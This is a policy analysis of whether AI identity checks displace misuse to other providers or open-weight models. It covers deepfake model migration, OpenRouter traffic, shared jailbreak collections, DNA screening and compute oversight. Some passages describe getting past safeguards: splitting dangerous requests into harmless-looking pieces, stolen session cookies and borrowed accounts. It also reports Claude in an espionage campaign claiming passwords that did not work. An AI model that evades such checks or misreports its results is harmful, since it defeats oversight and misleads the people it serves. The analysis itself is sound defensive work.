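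Civitai, a site for sharing image models, tightened its rules in the same few weeks. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models built for harmful uses, found that large numbers of these models moved to CivArchive, a less moderated site, right after Civitai introduced a stricter policy on 23 April. Yet the number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May. In May, Civitai also banned models designed to reproduce real people. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), deepfake makers then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

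*It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of deepfake tools on 4chan, an anonymous forum, in July and August 2025, and suggests that Civitai's ban may have displaced this sharing there. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also studied 4chan, among other forums. The two studies attribute extra activity on the same site to different events a few weeks apart, and neither can rule out the other's explanation.

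Models are also files, so "migration" here means copying. A new copy of a model on Hugging Face is evidence that people can still get it, but doesn't show that more people use it. Deleting a model may achieve little anyway, since *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports that 20 photographs can be enough to make a new model of a particular person.

Research on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, also comes close to measuring displacement but falls short. In January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation there to paying users, which is a weak identity check because a payment card usually carries a name. The campaign group CCDH had estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) later sampled public conversations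 from 19 February to 27 March. Grok made an image in 50,000 of them, and about 3% of those 50,000 produced a sexual image of a real person without consent. Misuse clearly continued after the restriction, but the first figure is a total and the second is a share, so comparing them can't show how much misuse fell, if it fell at all.

### Four dated changes

Four changes to AI access have dates, so researchers could still learn something by comparing what happened before and after each one.

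In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for documents if they wanted to use its most advanced models. A researcher could compare misuse of those models with misuse of the ones that didn't require verification. But the two sets of models differ in ability, and a model that required verification from launch has no earlier period to compare. It is also unclear which outcome to measure. Forrester expected that OpenAI wanted to block rogue developers, enforce usage limits and protect its models from theft, among other things. A check could make copying a model much harder and have almost no effect on fraud.

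Anthropic's document checks of April 2026 have no single start date, because the company asks only some users for documents, and at different times. Comparing users it asked with those it didn't would be misleading, since users who trigger an integrity check were already unusual. Comparing the prices of private Claude and ChatGPT accounts over the same months would be better. The growth in Chinese resale is weak evidence about the checks, since Anthropic's regional block seems to create most of the demand.

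Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicted that users might move to companies without checks or run their own models. Figures from OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, seem consistent with this prediction. By 22 November, Chinese models had led in weekly volume for 30 weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The streak therefore began in the week ending 3 May, within weeks of Anthropic's first passport requests.

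The timing is probably a coincidence. *State of AI, 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 73% in the week of 9 November 2026. It attributes their rise to better performance on long automated tasks, at far lower prices than most closed models. With a trend this steep, almost any new restriction on a closed model would seem to have driven people away.

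Unlike Anthropic's checks, the June withdrawal has exact dates but hardly any normal use before it. According to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), the government ordered it three days after launch. The end of the withdrawal on 1 July is more useful, because customers who left only because of it should then have started to return.

But the withdrawal affected everyone. No one could keep access by showing a passport or borrowing an account, so it can show where demand goes when a model disappears but not what an identity check does. Even the evidence on demand is mostly impressions. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, saw an opening for a Chinese rival, and PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* repeats a news agency's report of a sharp change in industry sentiment. PYMNTS adds that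 the government also limited access to OpenAI's models, which makes OpenAI a poor comparison.

OpenAI's gateway rule of 20 November 2026 would allow a comparison between OpenAI's models and other companies' models on the same gateways. OpenAI published the rule on 21 October, so resellers had a month to prepare. On the day it took effect, OpenAI also changed its rules on training other models, protecting children and high-stakes uses. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic's ownership rule had taken effect eight days earlier.

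The early figures are mixed. In the week ending 22 November, the combined volume of the leading Chinese models on OpenRouter fell by 6.7% while that of the leading American models rose, the opposite of what displacement from OpenAI would produce. However, the new rule applied for only three days of that week. The following week, open-weight models' share of tokens reached 78%, five percentage points higher than two weeks earlier. Neither change is unusual enough to attribute to the rule.

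### The claimed surge in underground demand

InfoStealers' *The Pulling of Mythos Offline* claims that the June withdrawal was "already driving a significant surge in the cybercrime underground". The post was online by 13 June, one day after the government's order. The site belongs to Hudson Rock, which sells intelligence about stolen credentials, and the post ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration.

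The post doesn't measure demand. Its only figure is more than 30,000 corporate credentials related to OpenAI that malicious software had collected from infected computers. These accumulated over an unstated period, so the figure can't show an increase, and OpenAI is not the company that had just withdrawn its models. The post also shows forum threads offering verified AI accounts, but doesn't compare their number with the number before 12 June.

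A rush for stolen accounts would also not have restored access to the withdrawn models, because Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. Criminals might have been stocking up on other accounts in case passport checks followed, as the post expected, but a single day is too short to tell.

The post's stronger argument is that a thief who copies the session cookie from someone's browser can take over a login that has already passed every check. Criminals do exploit other people's access, as ShinyHunters affiliates did with stolen AI keys. This is a good reason to expect tactical displacement after an identity check, but it isn't evidence of a surge in June.

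Testing the claim would require counting new requests for Claude accounts on the same forums each week, for perhaps two months before and after the order, and comparing them with requests for accounts at an unrelated service, such as a streaming site.

### Usable data and their biases

| Data | What they could show | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller prices | Whether accounts became scarcer | Rising demand also raises prices, and sellers may swap the model |
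| Reseller and gateway traffic | Where use went | Most customers are honest, and heavy users dominate |
| Forum mentions | What offenders want or offer | News and repeated advertisements inflate them, and private chats are missing |
| Banned accounts | Misuse that a company found | They rise when the company looks harder |
| Downloads of modified open-weight models | Interest in models without safeguards | Many downloaders are harmless, and one copy can serve many people |
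| Victim reports | The harm itself | Many victims stay silent, and few know which model the offender used |

Prices are more informative alongside sales. If the price of a verified account rises and sales fall, the check has probably made accounts harder to supply. If both rise, more people are probably trying to get around the check. Researchers would need to follow the same sellers throughout, because discounts vary so much between resellers that a change in the sample alone could shift the average.

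Open-weight models dominate OpenRouter traffic when it is measured in tokens, but closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of the spending. In October, an average request from an automated agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. The tokens used by a few programmers' agents could therefore easily obscure thousands of romance scammers changing providers.

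Banned accounts are not a count of people either, because resellers keep replacing them and one customer may pass through several bans.

Searching for harmful open-weight models by keyword is also unreliable. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, but its search terms included "realistic", which must also describe many harmless models. *Monet* found that some developers fill their model descriptions with sensitive keywords so that moderators will penalise anyone who copies them.

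Even direct evidence of misuse needs checking. An automated classifier flagged 2,643 of the Grok conversations, but after human review Fontana and colleagues put the number at about 1,500. Tighter controls could also increase complaints to regulators while reducing harm, because some complaints come from users who want fewer limits. *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’* (Novak, 2026) reports such complaints about Grok, obtained from the US Federal Trade Commission.

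### Providers in place of neighbourhoods

The weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in an adjacent area with the change in the protected area, could in principle work for AI. Provider A would introduce an identity check, provider B would be the most likely alternative, and provider C would be a control that the check doesn't affect. Instead of burglaries, a researcher would count, for example, confirmed scam operations at each provider in the six months before and after the check began.

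Suppose operations fall from 200 to 120 at A, rise from 80 to 120 at B, and stay at 400 at C. The quotient is (120/400 − 80/400) ÷ (120/400 − 200/400), or −0.5, which means that half of the misuse that left A turned up at B.

Now suppose the other half moved to C, raising it to 440, and nobody gave up. The quotient becomes (120/440 − 80/400) ÷ (120/440 − 200/400), or −0.32. Displacement is complete, but the formula puts it at about a third because some of it went to the control.

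A good control would have to follow the same wider trends in AI misuse as A without attracting anyone who leaves A. These requirements conflict, because a provider similar enough to share A's trends is usually similar enough to replace it. Nobody would switch to a company that only makes music, for example, but it is unlikely to follow the same trends in fraud. The control would also have to keep its own rules and models unchanged for a year, which few AI companies do.

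The counts may not be comparable. A provider that improves its detection will seem to have more misuse, and nobody counts what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. If the scammers who left A all downloaded such models, the counts at B and C would not change and the quotient would be zero, as if there had been no displacement.

Instead of using another provider as a control, a company could take accounts with similar warning signs, ask a randomly chosen half for documents, and leave the rest alone for a few months. The difference in misuse between the two groups would show how much the check removed from the company's own service, provided that blocked users didn't return through accounts in the other half. To find out where the misusers went, researchers would still need evidence from outside the company, such as whether the same scammers' bank accounts or phone numbers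 kept appearing in victims' reports.

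## Do checks at one company make misuse elsewhere easier or harder to stop?

Identity checks at one company can make misuse elsewhere easier to stop in some ways and harder in others. If the checks give defenders a strong model before attackers have one, defenders can fix software flaws early, and those fixes will hold whichever model an attacker uses later. But if a misuser switches to a model on his own computer, a company that might have warned his victims can no longer see what he is doing. The benefit may well outweigh the loss for hacking, but probably not for fraud.

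Measures against street crime have benefited neighbouring areas more often than they have pushed offenders into them. AI companies could produce a similar benefit in several ways, some much better supported by evidence than others.

### Overestimating the reach of a check

Checks at one company might deter misuse elsewhere if some misusers wrongly assume that every company asks for passports, but nobody seems to have tested whether this happens. People who read reseller forums would probably learn otherwise quickly, because sellers have an incentive to advertise what still works. Casual misusers are more likely to make the mistake, but they do the least harm, so the benefit would be small even if the mistake were common.

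### Names, accounts and evidence

An arrest can stop an offender at every provider, so a check that helps police make one would also reduce misuse at other companies. A verified name could also show that two accounts belong to the same person.

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a user who killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. OpenAI told a Canadian minister that its automated system had flagged the account, but that its reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that would have led them to contact the police. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police announced her name. If OpenAI had verified the same name for both accounts, it could have closed both, though that alone would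 not have alerted the police.

Prosecutors already use what people type into chatbots. ABC17 News reports that the evidence against a man charged with arson over the Palisades fire in California included his requests to ChatGPT, although investigators may have found them on his own devices. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known federal search warrant for an OpenAI user's data. The warrant came from an investigation of dark-web sites that hosted images of child sexual abuse, and the government has arrested a suspect.

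But OpenAI's records did not identify him. Undercover agents had talked to the suspect and worked out who he was from details he let slip, such as his work for a military base, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. In both cases the prompts could help show what the suspect did or thought, but investigators didn't need an AI company to identify him. No public prosecution seems to have depended on an identity document that an AI company collected. These checks are recent and prosecutions are slow, so it is too early to conclude that the checks don't help.

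### Sharing warnings and bans

Six large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share information about threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a deliberately narrow agreement, signed in March 2025. Members may share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Information about a romance scam falls outside these categories unless the scammer has found a new way around a model's safeguards.

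Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round safeguards. A company can block a known jailbreak whoever types it, so this benefit doesn't require identity checks. The Forum says that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it doesn't say how many misusers one member caught with another's help.

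The best public example of companies recognising the same misusers comes from the campaigns to copy Claude. Anthropic attributed some of these campaigns partly because other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, and it then shared technical indicators with AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked copying, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). All three lose money when someone copies their models, but they have less commercial reason to cooperate against a scammer whose victims aren't their customers.

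The Forum plans to include other frontier companies, but its six members don't include Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, whose open-weight models a misuser might switch to in order to avoid identity checks. Even if those developers joined, they couldn't act on a warning about someone who had already downloaded the weights.

A shared ban would affect a misuser more directly than a shared warning, but the Forum doesn't list bans or customers' names among the things its members exchange. OpenAI's new gateway rule comes closest to a shared ban, because approved gateways are supposed to refuse a user whom another has banned. But gateways also offer Claude, Gemini and Chinese models, and Huxiu says switching between them costs almost nothing. Someone banned from OpenAI's models on every gateway could presumably use another company's model through the same gateways.

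### Repairs that protect everyone

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, provides much better evidence of a benefit that spreads beyond one company. Anthropic chose the organisations rather than running identity checks, but trusted access schemes also aim to get strong models to defenders first.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. In July Microsoft released 622 fixes at once, a record at the time and about three times its usual number. Mythos seems to have been heavily involved, according to *Microsoft just released its biggest Patch Tuesday ever* (Fadilpašić,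 2026).

An attacker can't get around a software fix by switching models. Once people install the new version of Firefox, even someone with a private model that nobody can monitor can't exploit the 271 flaws it fixes.

The record is much weaker for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source code.

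| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a fix | 629 |

Only about one in eight of the reported flaws has a known fix, and a critical analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found an even lower share. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total grew by 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number of fixes grew by only 15.

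Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* why the two counts of fixes differ. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while Garrity used only the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft make to their own software. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to be harsh. Even by Anthropic's count, most of the flaws it has reported have no known fix.

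Human labour is the main constraint. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, assessed reports from Anthropic and found that 19 of 34 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

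Companies repairing their own code have been much faster. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because they didn't have to report each flaw to volunteers and wait. A head start therefore seems to help most when the people who get the model can also change the software.

Attackers have so far made little visible use of the flaws that Anthropic found. Of the 442 that are publicly catalogued, VulnCheck knows of only two that have been exploited. But the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, and Garrity argues that the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find it. That person might be an attacker. Defenders had a head start of several months, but most of the reported flaws still had no known fix in November, when Moonshot released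 the weights of a model that AISI found comparable to Mythos 5.

A head start helps defenders much less against scams, although their access to a model can sometimes stop fraud. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank block a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. But that criminal was impersonating a customer, while victims of romance scams usually send the money themselves.

### What Anthropic could see in the espionage campaign

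The strongest argument that checks make misuse harder to stop is that they can drive misusers away from the companies best placed to notice them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in unusual detail what a provider can observe. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' networks and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state.

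Because the group used Anthropic's service, investigators could count about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and confirm that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. They estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. They could see Claude's mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. They also found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams.

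The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It also improved its automatic filters, which should help it catch other attackers who use similar methods.

If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, Anthropic would have seen none of this. Each target would have had to notice the attack for itself, and a target that did would not have known about the others. The model's developer could not have banned anyone or learned from the group's methods.

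Other organisations can still see parts of an attack. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude, and mentions that Microsoft had published an account of one of the group's methods in July. But Anthropic could see the group's planning and scouting as well as its live operations, and identified more than 20 target organisations from them. A security firm that protects a victim's network usually sees an attack only once it has begun, so it can't give the same early warning.

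This visibility helps only when the company notices misuse and acts on it. Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign after some intrusions had succeeded, and OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police. A small romance scam might run on a monitored service for months without anyone noticing. In that case, the scammer's move to a private model would leave his victims no less protected than before.

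When an identity check drives misusers elsewhere, their activity remains at least partly traceable unless they run a model themselves or use a host that keeps no records.

### Which effect is larger

Identity checks can increase total harm if they push misusers to a weaker model that nobody monitors. Suppose a group does half as much harm each month after switching to a private model. It will still do more harm in total if the lack of monitoring lets it operate more than twice as long. Checks could easily have this effect at a company that usually finds such groups within weeks, but the risk is lower at one that seldom finds them.

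Early access for defenders probably reduces harm from hacking overall, given the scale of the repairs to Firefox and Microsoft's products, even if some attackers disappear from view. Much of that benefit comes from choosing defenders and giving them a strong model, so it would remain if AI companies never asked ordinary users for a passport. Checking everyone else helps preserve the defenders' head start only if attackers can't easily borrow an account or find an equally good model elsewhere.

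Checks at one company do little to help stop fraud elsewhere. The Forum's agreement doesn't cover ordinary scams, software fixes don't protect the victims, and a small open-weight model can write good enough scam letters. Unless checks lead to arrests or make many scammers give up, they probably make the remaining fraud somewhat harder to stop.

### Watching instead of blocking

Because a company can see how a misuser uses its model, it might sometimes do better to leave his account open and watch him. Suppose a scammer takes $1,000 a day with the company's model and would take $500 a day with a private one. If the company bans him now, his victims lose $55,000 over the next 110 days. If it watches him for ten days before banning him, they lose $10,000 and then another $50,000, unless the company has learned enough for police or banks to stop him. Watching him reduces expected losses if the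 chance of stopping him this way is above 10%.

That is a low threshold, but the company would knowingly help him rob people for ten days, and it would rarely know the odds. In the espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts while it was still investigating. If a misuser might build a weapon capable of mass killing, the information gained by waiting would not justify even a small chance of helping him succeed.

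A company can often keep monitoring a user without continuing to help them. After ChatGPT refused to help plan the smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the user kept coming back to it, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. This works less well against romance scammers, because a fraudulent love letter looks much like a sincere one and the model may not refuse to write it.

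Companies may also find it useful to work with some intermediaries rather than shut them all down. Huxiu speculates that OpenAI approved some gateways partly because they can watch for attempts to copy its models.

Police sometimes accept a delay for similar reasons. In the child abuse investigation, undercover agents kept talking to the suspect because they didn't yet know who he was, and they could eventually arrest him. An AI company can't arrest anyone, and if it has already verified a misuser's real name, it can give the name to the police without leaving the account open.

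## Which kinds of check would displace least, and at what cost to honest users?

Checks on what people do after AI has helped them, such as buying DNA or moving stolen money, would probably displace the least misuse, because switching models doesn't avoid them. They also spare most AI users, who never order DNA. But a lot of hacking involves no purchase or payment that anyone could check. For that kind of hacking, the best option is probably to check only people who want access to dangerous capabilities, provided that every company with a comparable model does the same.

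| Where the check sits | What it closes | What it leaves open | Honest people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every account | New accounts for banned users, impulsive misuse | Borrowed accounts, resellers, other providers, open-weight models | All users |
| Dangerous capabilities only | Direct access to the most harmful help | The same channels, plus everyday help with fraud | Mainly researchers and security staff |
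| Resellers and gateways | Anonymous use through approved services | Unapproved resellers, open-weight models | Gateway customers |
| Computing power | Large training runs by unknown customers | Running a model that already exists | AI developers |
| The physical or financial step | Turning AI's help into a weapon or money | Lax suppliers, and harm that needs no purchase or payment | DNA buyers, bank customers |

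### Every account, or only dangerous capabilities

Checking every account inconveniences many honest users for each misuser it blocks. Suppose a company has 10 million users, including 2,000 misusers, and 5% of the honest ones leave rather than show a passport. The company loses about 500,000 honest users to block at most 2,000 misusers. If it asks for passports only from the 100,000 users who want a dangerous capability, and 5% of the honest ones leave, it loses at most 5,000 honest users.

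*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a compromise with three tiers. People could anonymously use models meant for learning, would have to identify themselves to use research models, and could reach the most capable models only through a vetted organisation. The anonymous tier would meet a romance scammer's needs, but this is a smaller loss than it seems because a stricter rule would probably just send him to a small open-weight model.

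The argument for checking identity only for some capabilities is that people such as virologists need answers a company would refuse to give a stranger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends giving them access after verification and withdrawing it if they try to bypass the safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's ideas for how such a review might work. The company first decides which uses justify access. Applicants then state their intended use, much as many universities make scientists submit risky experiments for approval. The company checks their government ID, searches for their name on terrorist lists and in the news, and reviews their past queries. After approval, it monitors whether their queries still match the stated purpose. Shah and colleagues borrow some warning signs from banking, such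 as a sudden jump in activity or a change in who owns the account.

A company can limit a dangerous capability to approved users in two ways. It can give everyone else a version of the model that lacks the capability, or it can give everyone the full model and check permission only when a request involves the capability. The second way lets far more people use the better model. It also adds a barrier that simple jailbreaks can't remove, because a user who talks the model into answering still lacks permission. But it depends on recognising dangerous requests, and a patient misuser can split one into many that look harmless.

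An identity check triggered by suspicious requests should deter more people than one at sign-up, because a misuser can find out what triggers it only by making such a request, which the company can record.

Someone still has to decide who qualifies. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers get, leaves specific criteria for vetting them to future work. A bank's security team can easily prove what it does, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the model more and have only a username as proof.

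### Verified downloads

Özcan and colleagues propose something similar for open-weight models. Most would stay free to download, but developers would give high-risk ones only to credentialed researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data. But one leaked copy can supply everyone. If 1,000 researchers download a model and each has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak within the year is 63%. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them on the forum 4chan about a week later.

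Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model on someone else's servers and never receive the weights. This avoids the leak, but researchers lose much of what makes an open-weight model useful, including privacy and independence from the developer. Verified downloads may still be worthwhile for a model that would be dangerous for only a few months.

### Resellers and gateways

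If a gateway that offers many companies' models verifies its customers, someone it bans for misusing GPT can't switch to Claude through the same account. No single developer can block that switch. OpenAI's approval rule, for example, covers only OpenAI's models.

The new American policy on synthetic DNA deals with intermediaries more thoroughly. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, manufacturers, providers and third-party vendors must meet its requirements "individually or jointly", so sellers in a chain can't all assume that someone else checked the customer. An AI developer could similarly refuse to supply a gateway unless either it or the gateway had verified each user. This wouldn't stop resellers who pool accounts without permission, and some of the gateways' more privacy-conscious customers might switch to them.

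### Computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies verify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. Government and industry would set a threshold, measured in total calculations, and revise it as training became more efficient. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above the threshold and report any who matched a high-risk profile, and the government could make them refuse some of these customers. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so they wouldn't need to look at a customer's work to tell who was above the threshold.

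Egan and Heim's scheme covers the computing power used to train models but not the power used to run them, which a threshold suited to training would miss entirely. A 2023 presidential order on AI set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. A hacker who rents 16 H200 chips to run Kimi K3 gets at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so he would take almost 200 years to reach that threshold. A threshold low enough to catch him would also catch a great many ordinary businesses.

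It could still affect him indirectly, because a developer that can't rent enough chips has weaker models to publish. But the developer might split its training among several cloud companies and stay below the threshold at each, so Egan and Heim want the companies to cooperate. They also oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because those customers would find computing power elsewhere, and the American government could no longer see how much they used or shut it off.

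In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models. It had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the 2023 order a year later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has since proposed a stricter version, in which cloud companies would log how each verified customer used the chips and check their customers' names against American and United Nations sanctions lists.

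### Ordering DNA

An AI model might help someone design a virus, but that person still has to make it, and one obvious way to start is to order the DNA. The supplier can check both the order and the customer, whichever model the customer used. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined executives of DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

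The White House issued a new policy on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for life sciences will have to use certified suppliers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, or benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Apart from limited offline use, a benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

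The most obvious gap is that privately funded buyers aren't covered. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A May 2025 presidential order was meant to include that research, but the new policy only encourages suppliers to screen everyone. Congress could close the gap by passing a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. It would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

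Other gaps are technical. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays what scientists told the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that a bioterrorist could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them together. Buyers got round the limits on cold medicine in much the same way. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't cover benchtop DNA synthesisers already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit, agree in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening gene-length orders is inadequate by itself, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces. They know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

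A buyer can also go abroad. British guidance tells suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, and an international technical standard has existed since 2024. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt the standard. As a result, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the scrutiny an order gets can depend more on the supplier and country than on how dangerous the order is.

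Monrad and colleagues have a goal relevant to displacement, which they call "strategic ambiguity". They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and rules and disclosures that leave a misuser unsure which of the remaining suppliers would let an order through. The new American policy may work against this, because the government will publish a list of certified suppliers. Honest buyers need the list, but a misuser can use it to look for companies that aren't certified. Some unlisted companies will screen anyway, so he risks being reported if he guesses wrong.

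Even with these gaps, evading a DNA check is much harder than opening an account with another chatbot. Joining dozens of short fragments correctly is laboratory work, and a small group that needed AI's help may not be able to do it.

### Getting paid

A romance scammer has to collect his victims' money. Banks must check who their customers are, so he often needs an account belonging to someone else, known as a money mule. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The mule's bank therefore loses money if it fails to notice the mule.

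The scammer can ask for cryptocurrency or gift cards, which the British rule doesn't cover. That is displacement too, but it makes the scam less likely to work, because some victims won't know how to buy cryptocurrency and the extra steps give the rest time to think. A check on payments also protects people from scammers who never used AI. It does nothing about spies, who steal information instead of asking for money.

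### One rule for every company

If only one company checks identity, people who misuse its model can switch to an equally good one. Suppose the company blocks 100 hackers, and 80 of them move to a competitor and do as much harm as before. The check then removes 20% of the harm. If every company with a comparable model checks identity, those 80 have to use an open-weight model that is a few months behind. If that halves the harm they can do, the check removes 60%. Scammers lose almost nothing by using the open-weight model, so checks by every company would hardly reduce scams more than a check by one.

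Companies have a commercial reason not to be the first to require identity checks, since the last company to adopt them gains the customers who are reluctant to be checked elsewhere. DNA suppliers already have this problem. NTI notes that the new policy's preamble describes responsible firms competing against others that skip safeguards, and that major American manufacturers have endorsed a law covering the whole domestic market.

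Foreign companies might follow such a law if they wanted American customers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, think DNA screening could spread abroad this way. The same pressure could work on a foreign company that sells access to a closed model, but it is much weaker against a developer that gives its weights away. Özcan and colleagues report that in mid-2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous for help with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek had already published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure danger, so DeepSeek's model may have been the safer of the two, but no common rule required anyone to check before DeepSeek published the weights.

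Competition law is a further obstacle to a voluntary agreement. If rivals agree to turn away the same customers, a court may treat it as an illegal boycott. Egan and Heim recommended that the US government publish guidance on what cloud companies may tell each other about risky customers. A legal requirement would avoid most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal. It could still favour large companies, which can spread the cost of checks over more users. Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks of DNA legislation.

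### What honest users lose

Some honest people can't pass an identity check. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have ID that the check doesn't accept. OpenAI's original rule for organisations required ID from a supported country, so an Iranian student in Toronto with only an Iranian passport could have failed even though OpenAI does business in Canada. People who live in unsupported countries lose more, because they could get around a location block with a VPN but don't have the ID that the check requires.

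Some people could pass an identity check but have good reasons not to take one. Security researchers often publish under a pseudonym because companies have threatened to sue people who report flaws, and a researcher in an authoritarian country may face worse than a lawsuit. South Korea's real-name rule seems to have discouraged critics of the government more than it discouraged bullies.

In a primer on customer checks, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, raises a wider privacy concern. People confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, and a verified account attaches their legal name to what they say. BlueDot replies that such conversations rarely need a dangerous capability. That is a strong argument for requiring identity checks only for dangerous capabilities, but it does little to reassure users if the AI company also asks for passports during routine integrity checks.

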